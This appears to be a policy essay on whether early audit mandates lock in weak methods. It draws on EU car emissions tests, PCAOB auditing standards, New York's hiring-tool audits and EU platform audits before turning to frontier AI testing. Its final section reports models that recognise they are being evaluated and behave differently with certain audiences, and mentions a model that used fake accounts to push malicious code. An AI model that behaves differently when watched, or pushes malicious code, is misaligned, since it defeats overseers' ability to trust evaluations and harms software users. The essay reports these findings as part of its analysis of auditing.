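Since 2021, new cars in the EU have had to carry a device that records their fuel use, so regulators no longer depend on volunteers to check the test. Díaz and colleagues analysed records from about 8 million cars. Combustion-engine cars, excluding plug-in hybrids, emitted 18% more CO2 than their official figures in 2021 and 19% more in 2023. Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions* reported that the European Commission's first figures for this gap, from a much smaller batch of 2021 cars, were 23.7% for petrol and 18.1% for diesel. The ICCT's 2015 prediction was therefore about right on both the size of the improvement and the loopholes.

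The largest loophole concerns plug-in hybrids, which can run on a battery or on fuel. The WLTP measures emissions in both modes, and regulators then assume what share of the driving is electric, called the utility factor. The blog post *Good on Paper* (LeRaffl, 2026) gives the example of a car that emits almost nothing on its battery and 160 grams per kilometre on petrol. Its official figure is 0.25 × 160 = 40 grams per kilometre if regulators assume that 75% of its driving is electric, and 120 grams if they assume 25%.

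The assumed share of electric driving has been much too high. Díaz and colleagues found that plug-in hybrids registered in 2023 emitted about five times their official figures. Those registered in 2024 averaged 145 grams of CO2 per kilometre on the road and 24 in the test, according to T&E's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*.

The second of the EU's two scheduled corrections to the utility factor was due on November 29, 2026, and manufacturers lobbied to cancel it. On November 28, the Commission proposed keeping the 2025 values until January 2030 for plug-in hybrids with an electric range of at least 80 kilometres (Potter, *EU Freezes Tougher Plug-In Hybrid Emissions Rules Until 2030*). A committee was due to vote on the proposal on December 8. Manufacturers have good reason to want the delay, because a company pays €95 per registered car for every gram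 by which its average exceeds the limit. A company that registered a million cars and exceeded the limit by 5 grams would owe €475 million.

In this case the regulators already know the number is wrong, have road data from hundreds of thousands of cars, and can change the number without a new act of parliament. Giving an agency the power to revise a method is evidently not enough to make it do so.

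### Temporary standards that stayed

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to regulate the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Until then, auditors had written their own standards through their professional body. The new board had no standards and needed some at once, so in April 2003 it adopted the profession's standards on auditing, quality control, ethics and independence. In *Establishment of Interim Professional Auditing Standards* (2003), the board adopted the generally accepted auditing standards exactly as they stood on April 16, 2003, and called the arrangement transitional.

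The PCAOB said it would later decide whether to keep, change or repeal each temporary standard. It replaced several over the following years, but kept the four that set out an auditor's general duties, such as independence and professional scepticism, until *General Responsibilities of the Auditor in Conducting an Audit* (PCAOB, 2024) replaced them with AS 1000. The new standard applies to accounts for financial years that began on or after December 15, 2024, so the four temporary standards lasted more than 21 years.

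Others have lasted even longer. PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* shows that in November 2026 the board was still considering changes to its interim standards on fraud, illegal acts by clients, and whether a company can stay in business. Its staff had not finished a project plan for any revision of the fraud standard, although the Enron fraud was one reason the board was created.

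This case for P3 is weaker than it looks, because a standard can be old without being out of date. The board says the general principles it replaced in 2024 "remain sound", and it mostly reorganised and clarified them. An auditor's duty to be sceptical doesn't go out of date the way a driving pattern does. The same package did revise one clearly outdated procedure, cutting the time auditors have to complete their files from 45 days to 14. Auditors had stopped working on paper long before, and the extra month gave them more time to alter the files improperly.

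The Illinois Act also refers to "generally accepted auditing standards" but gives no date, so an auditor there can follow the standards as they change. Auditors under the PCAOB's 2003 rule could not do this until the board acted.

### A new standard replaced after three years

Sarbanes-Oxley also required audits of companies' internal controls over financial reporting, such as the rule that one employee approves a payment and another makes it. Auditors had little experience of checking these controls on such a scale, so the PCAOB wrote Auditing Standard No. 2 (AS 2) in 2004. It first applied to large companies' accounts from late 2004.

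Companies complained that auditors were testing trivial controls at great expense. According to Compliance Week, the prescriptive requirements in AS 2 led auditors to do too much. The board acknowledged that costs had been higher than expected and that some of the work seemed unnecessary. On December 19, 2006, it proposed a replacement. Auditors would concentrate on the accounts most likely to contain a serious error, and could reduce some tests based on earlier years' results. They could also make more use of work by a company's internal auditors, as Cooley explained at the time.

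The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which must approve the board's standards, approved the new one, AS 5, in July 2007. AS 5 took effect for financial years ending on or after November 15, 2007, about three years after the first audits under AS 2. The board has since amended it and renumbered it AS 2201, but it is still in use.

Many audits under AS 2 were apparently useful as well as excessive, despite the standard's reputation for box-ticking. In PCAOB's *Statement on Adoption of Auditing Standard No. 5 and Related Proposals*, a board member said that companies had found and corrected thousands of deficiencies in their controls. The member was defending the board's record, however, and a count of deficiencies doesn't show how much fraud or error the corrections prevented.

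It is also unclear whether AS 5 made audits better or just cheaper. Companies could see their audit bills fall, but weaknesses that a lighter audit had missed were hard to spot. Compliance Week reported that the new standard did nothing about auditors' fear of lawsuits, which gave them a reason to continue tests that AS 5 no longer required.

### Why some methods changed faster

| Method | Who could revise it | First clear evidence of a problem | Replacement or correction | Delay |
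|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEDC | European Commission, with a committee of member states | 2012 | 2017 to 2018 | 5 to 6 years |
| Utility factor for plug-in hybrids | The same | 2020 | Partly in 2025; the next step may move to 2030 | 5 to 10 years |
| AS 2 | PCAOB, with SEC approval | First audits, from late 2004 | November 2007 | About 3 years |
| Interim standards on general duties | The same | No clear date | December 2024 | 21 years after adoption |
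| Interim standards on fraud, illegal acts and business survival | The same | No clear date | None by December 2026 | 23 years after adoption, so far |

The PCAOB had the same powers over AS 2 as over the interim standards and needed the same SEC approval to change them, yet it replaced AS 2 in three years and left some of the interim standards in place for more than twenty. The power to revise was necessary for replacing a standard, but it can't explain the difference in timing.

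Slow procedure cannot explain the delay either. The SEC approved AS 5 seven months after the board proposed it, and AS 1000 after 17 months. For AS 1000, almost 20 of the 21 years of delay came before the board proposed anything.

The board began revising AS 2 quickly because thousands of companies could see on their invoices what the standard cost them. The cost of an old standard on fraud was less visible. If the standard helped a fraud go undetected, investors would lose money later without knowing that a better one might have prevented the loss.

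The cost of the NEDC was similarly hard to see. DW's *ICCT* (2015) reported that the gap between tested and actual fuel use cost the average driver about €450 a year in extra fuel. Drivers saw their fuel bills but couldn't tell how much of the difference came from the test and how much from their own driving. Manufacturers benefited from a test that made their cars look cleaner, and were much better organised than drivers.

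This suggests that regulators tend to correct methods that are too strict sooner than methods that are too lenient. Two events in late 2026 fit the pattern. One is the Commission's proposal on plug-in hybrids. The other is the PCAOB's decision to ease its new quality control standard for audit firms before it took effect (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard*). The SEC approved the changes, and the standard was to apply from December 15 (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*). Exceptions include the WLTP, which was stricter than the test it replaced, and AS 1000, which shortened auditors' deadlines.

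If AI audits follow the same pattern, developers will quickly complain about an audit step that takes them months of work, and the state will probably hear them. A test that misses a dangerous ability would do developers no harm until somebody misused the model, and it would help them pass. The weakest methods would then be the most likely to be locked in, mainly because developers who benefit from them would not want to switch, just as the manufacturers who benefited from the NEDC did not. This differs from Arthur's model, where everyone might gain by switching together.

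Given the actual delays, the earlier estimate for a state agency also looks optimistic. It assumed a one-year delay, which left methods that last 18 months outdated 40% of the time. With the three-year delay of AS 2, the share rises to 3 / (1.5 + 3), or 67%. With the five years the EU took to begin replacing the NEDC, it is 77%. To do better, a state would need a regulator that looked for failures before anyone complained. A fixed revision date might help, but the EU's experience with one for plug-in hybrids suggests that it may not be enough.

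### What two famous cases can show

These histories show that P3 can come true even in rich countries with experienced regulators, but not how often it does. The NEDC is well known because it failed and a scandal broke out at the same time. A test that regulators updated every few years would attract no campaign reports and probably wouldn't appear in a discussion of lock-in. Power's critics made the same complaint about his examples of audits.

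Japan and the United States both changed their methods for testing cars' fuel use. ICCT (2017) compared the gap in four large markets. Japan replaced its old test with a newer one during the period studied, and the United States introduced a method with five driving cycles to make the fuel figures on consumer labels more realistic. China, however, used Europe's NEDC, so a flawed method had spread to a country whose regulators didn't write it.

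In an older and more literal US example of freezing, Congress set limits on manufacturers' average fuel economy and required regulators to test cars with the procedures they had used for model year 1975, or ones that gave comparable results. Regulators could therefore modernise the label for buyers but not the compliance test, so they used two sets of figures for the same cars. No current law or proposal on AI audits fixes a test in this way.

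A fairer study would list every test or audit method that legislators prescribed in, say, the 1990s, and record when each stopped working well and when regulators replaced it. It would have to include methods that still work, because keeping those is not a failure.

The two cases also provide little evidence about immature methods, which are the subject of the objection. The NEDC was based on a test almost 40 years old when the EU made its CO₂ limits binding, and the interim auditing standards came from a long-established profession. AS 2 was the only new method, and regulators replaced it fastest. This is some evidence against the idea that young methods are especially likely to freeze, but it is a single case, and the change might have come much later if AS 2 had been too lenient.

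### No test or a stale one

P5 is the claim that waiting is better than mandating a weak method. It is true of the NEDC only if Europe would have done better without binding limits until it had a realistic test. The available figures make this doubtful but don't disprove it.

ICCT (2024) compared German cars built in 2009 with those built in 2022, excluding battery-electric cars and plug-in hybrids. Official emissions fell by 19.5%, after adjusting for the change of test, but emissions on the road fell by only 5.8%, from 172 to 162 grams per kilometre. The real reduction was therefore less than a third of the official one. It was still an improvement, although some of it might have happened without the limits, because drivers also want to save fuel.

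For more recent years, the result depends on which cars the comparison includes. Díaz and colleagues estimate that average road emissions of all new cars in the EU fell by 15% between 2018 and 2023, while official emissions fell by 28%. Road emissions of cars with combustion engines fell by only about 1%. Nearly all the progress came from battery-electric cars, which the rules count as zero. Manufacturers don't need to optimise these cars for the test, because they have no exhaust emissions. The limits seem to have worked best where the measurement was hardest to distort.

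The outdated test also misled car buyers, and governments based taxes and subsidies on its results. Buyers could still have identified the more efficient models if every car had exceeded its official figure by the same percentage. But the ICCT found that while the average excess was 40%, some cars, including mid-range Mercedes, BMW and Peugeot models, exceeded their figures by 50%. A wrong ranking can be worse than no ranking for buyers who would otherwise have been sceptical.

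Waiting might not have produced a better test sooner, either. The gap became a political issue largely because the limits made the official figures matter, and the ICCT began its reports three years after the limits became binding. But the limits also gave manufacturers more reason to defend the old test.

The EU could have adopted the limits in 2009 and also checked the test results on the road from the start, as it has done with fuel meters since 2021. Drivers were already recording their fuel use, and the ICCT used those records to measure the gap back to 2001. An AI regulator would find this harder because there is no equivalent meter for catastrophic risk.

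## What happened under the first AI audit mandates

New York City has required yearly audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. The European Union requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms, whose auditors published their first reports in late 2024. Both mandates began before auditors had agreed on how to do the audits, so they are the closest available test of P2, P3 and P4 for algorithms, although neither law concerns catastrophic risk.

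Critics have called both mandates disappointing. A mandate can disappoint because companies avoid the audit, auditors check the wrong thing, or officials don't enforce the law. The objection that early mandates freeze weak methods and produce box-ticking concerns only the second problem. Even while audit methods are weak, a government can make avoidance harder by defining clearly who needs an audit, and it can improve enforcement by hiring more inspectors.

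### New York's impact ratio

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from screening candidates with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results. The law requires auditors to test for unequal effects by race and sex but does not specify a metric. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection chose one in a rule it adopted in April 2023.

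The metric is the impact ratio, which an auditor calculates by dividing the share of a group that the tool selects by the share for the group selected at the highest rate. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The men's ratio is 0.5 / 0.5 = 1, and the women's is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

This calculation comes from guidelines on hiring tests that US federal agencies issued in 1978. Under their four-fifths rule, agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, so the women's ratio in the example is exactly at the threshold. The federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb". New York's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although it might face a lawsuit under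 other laws.

Many tools score candidates instead of selecting them. The auditor then compares the share of each group that scored above the median for all candidates. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women did, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1, which looks fair. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers and 16 of them are men, women get interviews at a quarter of the men's rate.

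Small groups cause another problem. In the city's example, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.789. One more selection would have raised it to about 0.90. The rule lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and these women are 0.7% of the 2,571 applicants, so an auditor could omit the only ratio below 0.8 in the example.

The impact ratio also doesn't measure whether a tool picks people who can do the job, or how it treats older or disabled applicants. These gaps are serious, but they don't result from the method being new, because the calculation was already 45 years old when New York applied it to software that each employer can set up differently.

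### Employers that published nothing

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers in late 2023 for the audits and notices that the law requires. They drew the employers at random from a list made up mostly of companies that hire Cornell graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might, and the researchers checked what they found. Only 18 employers had posted an audit report, and 13 a notice telling candidates about the tool. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

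The researchers don't conclude that the other 373 employers broke the law. The city's rule covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Outsiders can't see how an employer weighs the output, so they can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them. One company had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York.

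The definition was narrow partly because of lobbying. *Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024) draws on public comments on the rule and interviews with 16 auditors and other experts. Software vendors pressed for a narrower definition, while civil society groups warned that employers would use the wording to declare themselves exempt.

Several auditors said other employers had paid them for an audit and then declined to post it. A low ratio could help a rejected candidate sue, whereas the city's fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day. Employers with bad results therefore had good reason to hide them, which may be why only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8.

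The published results are a poor guide to how much bias there is because employers could choose whether to publish. This looks like P4, but a more accurate metric wouldn't have helped and might have given employers more to hide. The Illinois law's thresholds are numerical, so frontier developers would find it harder to argue that they are exempt from it.

### Audits that could not detect bias

The audits that employers and vendors did publish are better evidence for the objection. Gerchick and colleagues found 116 of these audits, in 44 reports, from July 2023 to early November 2024.

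The worst audits did not test the tool at all. The rule allows auditors to use test data when an employer has too few real applicants for a statistically meaningful audit, and 16% of the reports did so. In some of these, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. Random scores put about half of every group above the median, so the ratios between groups come out near 1 whether or not the tool is biased.

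More often the auditor had real data with large gaps. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and auditors left those people out of the calculation. If the tool in the earlier example had also rejected 50 women whose sex was not recorded, the women's true selection rate would be 40 / 150, or 27%, and their true ratio would be 0.53 instead of 0.8. If it had selected all 50, the true ratio would be 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues estimated that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 under the least favourable assumption of this kind. The figure dropped to 28% when they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others.

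Auditors also disagreed about the formula. The rule compares every group with the most-selected one, so no ratio should exceed 1, but 54% of the audits included at least one ratio above 1. The auditors had generally made different choices about which groups could serve as the comparison.

The experts Groves and colleagues interviewed described similar problems with data. Some auditors guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, which the rules forbid. One client had no data on sex and assumed an even split because the national population is about half female. Vendors often refused to hand over data because the law binds only the employers who use their software. An auditor said someone acting in bad faith could easily choose records that "would give stellar results".

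Most of these failures concern what the city didn't specify. It prescribed the ratio but left auditors to decide how to get access to the tool and what evidence to collect, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out. Stricter rules on data would have prevented many of the bad audits. The failures therefore support the trade associations' complaint about vague duties more than the claim that mandates freeze methods.

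However, not all the audits were reassuring, as 53% of those Gerchick and colleagues collected had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the much lower figure in *Null Compliance*, because one audit contains many ratios and the later collection was larger. Some auditors told Groves and colleagues that the law had made clients more interested in responsible AI. One compared the law to a first pancake, which always turns out badly but has to come before the better ones.

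### Weak enforcement and an unchanged rule

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 report. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits. In addition, 75% of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the right department.

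The city had taken the 32 companies from researchers' lists of published audits, so it checked employers that had at least tried to comply. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the department fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations but declined to search for violators beyond those named in complaints. (Their employer, DCI Consulting, is one of the main firms conducting these audits.) Employers that published nothing therefore still face little risk of enforcement.

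Better enforcement would have exposed some of the bad audits, since the potential violations included problems with data and auditors' independence. But an official who enforced the rule perfectly would still have to accept a ratio based on the median, even if it missed bias among the top candidates.

The department changed the metric once, before anyone had to use it. Its September 2022 draft used average scores, and by December it had switched to the median. One auditor complained that the change caused delays and extra work. Since the rule took effect, the metric seems to have stayed the same. A copy of the law that a municipal lawyers' association posted in May 2026 still contains the 2023 rule. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees but does not order a new way to audit the tools.

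P2 is therefore partly true in New York. The statute left the method open, but the department's rule made one metric the legal minimum. Auditors could have done more, yet the minimum became normal practice within a year or so, and nearly every audit that Gerchick and colleagues reviewed covered only the required groups.

The evidence for P3 is weaker. The city has kept a flawed metric for more than three years, although the department could revise it without a new statute. But the main flaws were there from the start, so the metric didn't outlast its validity as P3 describes. It's also unclear whether investment in the old method keeps the metric in place. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software that their audit firm built around the city's rule. They would have to rewrite some of it if the metric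 changed, but they still published a list of the rule's weaknesses. The department attributed its limited enforcement to a lack of resources, which may also explain why it hasn't revisited the rule.

New York's experience also complicates NTIA's argument that mandates make methods mature. Auditors and researchers learned from the first audits and had identified most of the problems by early 2024, but the city didn't use what they learned.

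### Europe's audit rules

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets special rules for platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, TikTok and Google Search. Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) explains that Article 37 requires each of them to pay for an independent audit every year. The audit covers dozens of duties, ranging from concrete ones, such as telling people what happened to content they reported, to very broad ones. For example, Articles 34 and 35 require platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks" to things like public health, civic discourse and fundamental rights, including risks from recommendation algorithms.

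Auditors must reach "a reasonable level of assurance", according to *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*. In October 2023 the European Commission added a delegated regulation, a set of detailed rules it can issue without a new act of parliament. For each duty, the auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) notes that if an opinion isn't positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a time for completing them.

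The method comes from financial auditing. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) describes a draft of the delegated regulation that required auditors to consider three kinds of risk: that a platform is prone to break a rule (inherent risk), that its own safeguards fail to catch the violation (control risk), and that the auditor misses it too (detection risk). Financial auditors often multiply the three. If inherent risk is 50% and control risk is 40%, there is a 20% chance of a violation that the platform hasn't caught. An auditor who wants no more than a 5% chance of wrongly approving the platform must then test enough to bring detection risk down to 25%.

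The formula works if the auditor can recognise a violation. For example, she can sample user complaints and count the late replies. But it doesn't help her decide how much harm to public debate a recommendation algorithm can cause before the platform breaks the law.

### What the platform audits found

Few platforms could avoid these audits, because the Commission decides which ones need them and publishes the list. All 19 services in the first round produced a report. By December 2025, 23 of the 25 services then on the list had published a second-round report. The other two had joined the list only in 2024.

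The auditors were also far from uniformly lenient. Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act’s First Risk Assessments* reported a negative overall opinion for every company except Wikipedia. (Compact's *From regulation to reality* likewise counts 18 of 19, although a later chart by the accounting firm KPMG implies 16.) A few failed duties were enough to make the overall opinion negative, so the results for individual duties are more informative. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds:

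| Opinions on individual duties | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

KPMG conducts some of these audits itself, so it has an interest in showing that they work. Its figures leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion.

Auditors were often strict about concrete duties. In the second round, 43% of platforms got a negative opinion on notifying people promptly of decisions about content they had reported, up from 15% a year earlier. Many auditors also tested results on these duties directly, whereas Power expected them to check a platform's internal controls instead. At Zalando, an online clothes shop, the auditors never found the controls good enough to rely on.

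### Systemic risk

The audits were much weaker on systemic risk. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, read all 19 first-round reports and found that auditors mostly checked procedure, meaning whether a platform had a documented process for assessing risks and had linked each risk to a measure against it. Only X, formerly Twitter, got a negative opinion on the systemic risk duties.

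Platforms must assess the risks of a new feature before launch if the feature is likely to have a critical impact. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer policies on when to do this assessment. They did not say whether any particular feature should have had one, because that would have required them to decide what counts as critical. Albert concludes that platforms were largely left to define the standards for judging their own work.

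The second round shows the same contrast. KPMG found that 87% of opinions on the duty to keep the documents behind a risk assessment were positive, compared with 32% on identifying and assessing the risks and 30% on reducing them. Few opinions on these last two duties were negative, at 5% and 9%. In most other cases, auditors either gave a positive opinion with comments, typically asking for more formal documentation, or reached no conclusion.

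Other researchers found inconsistency even on simpler duties. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared eight platforms on the requirement to let influencers declare paid content. Auditors judged all eight compliant, but they seemed to understand the requirement differently and applied different levels of rigour. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) reports inconsistent methods and uneven technical depth in first-round audits of recommendation algorithms at Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) found significant problems in how first-round auditors checked platforms' transparency data.

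This is the best evidence for P4 in either mandate. Auditors found violations where the law set a clear duty, but they checked paperwork where nobody had agreed on what good performance looks like, as Meyer and Rowan's theory predicts. The DSA's systemic-risk duties are also the ones most like the Illinois requirements, since both let the company write its own account of the risks and how it will manage them.

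### Auditors who declined to conclude

In the first round, the auditors of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok gave no opinion on systemic risk because the Commission was already investigating those platforms. They followed guidance from the European Contact Group, an association of large audit firms that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO. The stated reason was that the Commission might have evidence the auditors hadn't seen. Albert suspects they also feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them.

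X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, ignored this guidance. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation algorithm, advertising and content moderation affected systemic risks. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations, citing the Commission's investigation, and hired BDO for the next round. BDO withheld its conclusions on the duties under investigation. Only one other platform from the first round, AliExpress, changed auditors.

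Even auditors who followed the guidance applied it differently. KPMG notes that X still got a negative overall opinion in the second round because of the many investigations, while Facebook and Instagram's auditors gave no overall opinion for the same reason.

The guidance is an example of the indirect route to P2. The law didn't tell auditors to withhold opinions, and the legal scholar Daniel Holznagel has questioned whether it allows them to. Auditors adopted the practice together in the first year, the Commission didn't object, and the practice continued into the second year. A platform with a critical auditor could then switch to one that withheld opinions, just as plant owners in Gujarat could choose lenient auditors. The Commission could probably end the practice by stating that it expects a conclusion, so the regulator is partly to blame.

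### What changed between rounds

KPMG reports that most platforms had a general framework for assessing risks by the second round of audits, whereas many had lacked a formal process a year earlier. No audit opinions on recommendation algorithms were negative in the second round, down from between 13% and 25% in the first, depending on the duty. Many platforms still explained too little about how their algorithms weigh different factors.

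These figures can't show whether users became safer. Platforms may have fixed real problems, improved their documents, or found auditors easier to satisfy in the second year. An outside measurement could distinguish these possibilities, as the back-checks did in Gujarat, but nobody has repeated the platform audits with a second auditor. Some changes are evidence against pure box-ticking. For example, the DSA requires platforms to offer users a feed that doesn't rely on profiling, and a platform can't do that just by writing a policy.

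The standards behind the audits also changed. In July 2025 the Commission issued guidelines on protecting minors, which KPMG expects to become the main benchmark for auditors from the third round. Codes of conduct on hate speech and disinformation have widened what auditors must check. The Commission made these changes within three years of the first audit period, without amending the DSA. So P3 has not come true in general, although auditors have continued to withhold opinions. It is still early to judge, since the third round of reports came out only in late 2026. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, built a searchable library of the reports because they are so long and hard to understand.

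Enforcement has moved slowly. By January 2026 the Commission had opened 15 investigations and concluded three, two with binding commitments and one with a fine. It fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking transparency rules, but had not yet decided whether X had broken the rules on systemic risk. On December 4, 2026, the Commission opened a call for evidence on how the DSA is working. *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (The Brussels Times, 2026) lists complaint systems and codes of conduct among the topics, but not audits.

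The DSA will soon apply to ChatGPT, which the Commission listed as a very large search engine in August 2026, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*. OpenAI will therefore need an auditor to judge how it assesses systemic risks from the service. Unless the Commission defines a good assessment more clearly, that auditor will have the same reasons as other DSA auditors to check the documents and leave OpenAI to judge the risks.

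## How frontier AI tests age and what developers do with the findings

The ratio New York chose for hiring tools was already 45 years old, so the city's experience is little help in judging methods that go out of date quickly. Tests of frontier AI models do go out of date quickly, and there is direct evidence for this part of P1, the claim that present methods are provisional. Researchers have also counted how often frontier developers publicly acted on outside testers' findings, which provides some direct evidence on P4 and P5.

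### From 5% to 98% in fourteen months

The research group Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems that it mostly keeps private. The hardest ones take a specialist several days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. This top tier had 50 problems when it came out in July 2025, and the best model solved about 5% of them. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 31% in January 2026 (Epoch AI, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro later scored 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that had defeated every earlier model, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI (henry, 2026, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*).

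Researchers call a test saturated when the best models score so high that its scores no longer distinguish them. The top tier became saturated in about 14 months, less than the 18 months assumed in the earlier estimates of how long a fixed method would be out of date. American regulators took three years to replace their first standard on internal controls. If replacing an audit method took as long, a method that lasts 14 months would be outdated 72% of the time (3 / (1.17 + 3)). If an auditor could switch within three months, this would fall to 18%.

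Some of the rise came from changes to the test. Epoch gave models ten times as much text to work with from November 2025, corrected two faulty problems in January, and later issued a second version of the tier, which Astra took. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to 28 of the original 48 private problems. This access doesn't seem to have helped its earlier models, since GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of those 28 and 50% of the 20 that Epoch had withheld. Skill at mathematics differs from skill at building weapons, so tests of dangerous abilities may stay useful for a longer or shorter time than this benchmark.

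Saturation is at least easy to notice, because a score of 98% leaves little room above it. It also tends to make a safety test too strict. If a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that passes a test of dangerous knowledge, a saturated test triggers them for every new model, including some that don't need them. The developer then has a reason to ask for a harder test. The history of car and accounting standards suggests that regulators fix this kind of fault fairly soon.

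*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) presents a new benchmark of 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026. Epoch didn't have to ask a regulator before introducing it. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in a form that a computer can check. Astra scored 3% with a budget of $300 per problem.

### One model, two scores

Testers don't yet agree on how to run a test. ARC Prize, a foundation that publishes puzzle benchmarks, tested Astra on one called ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a score of 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes tasks to a model and carries out its moves. The same model scored 99.9% with a different harness, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). OpenAI advertised the higher score. Both scores are correct, but if a law set a pass mark of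 80% and didn't specify the harness, whoever chose the harness would decide whether the model passed.

Outsiders rarely check a published score. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collects 101,955 results covering 49,865 combinations of a model and a benchmark. For 98.2% of those combinations, only one party had reported a score. In the 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider had reported one, developers supplied none of the basic details needed to repeat the test, and outsiders supplied 16.6% of them. A second auditor would find it very difficult to repeat the tests with so little information.

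A network of government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union completed its first guidance on good testing practice in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance (NAAIMES, 2026) does not cover attempts to break a model's safeguards or subject experts' assessments of its abilities. It also leaves the special problems of testing agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with software tools, to other guidance. An auditor checking whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon would need guidance on most of these omitted topics.

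P1 therefore doesn't depend on trade associations' claims. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, supports a role for outside evaluators but writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. She worries that talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse". She proposes making the evidence about risk public, since nobody can develop standards from private judgments. The trade associations instead wanted the state to wait for standards.

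### Models that suspect a test

A test can also stop working without a visible change in its scores. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release, reported in December 2026 that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) treats this as part of a wider decline in people's ability to oversee such models. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese account of the findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

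Because Mythos 5.2 showed signs of suspecting a test in 96% of runs, testers would have only about four runs in every 100 without such signs to compare with the rest. This makes it hard to measure how suspicion affected the model's behavior. The 96% figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaved better because it suspected a test, since a model can consider that possibility and then ignore it.

Other researchers have found that models adjust to their audience. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that the effects were small on average, but that models were more cautious with people who seemed to work at AI companies. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones don't. "We don't really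 know how to solve it as a field," said Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce. Language models can recognise a test without anyone deliberately programming them to, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that recognised a laboratory test.

Even experts who study the same incident can disagree about why a model behaves well. After a cybersecurity test went wrong in July 2026, both AISI and Anthropic found that newer models behaved better than the one involved. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree on whether the improvement comes from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested. An auditor with less time and access would find it harder to decide.

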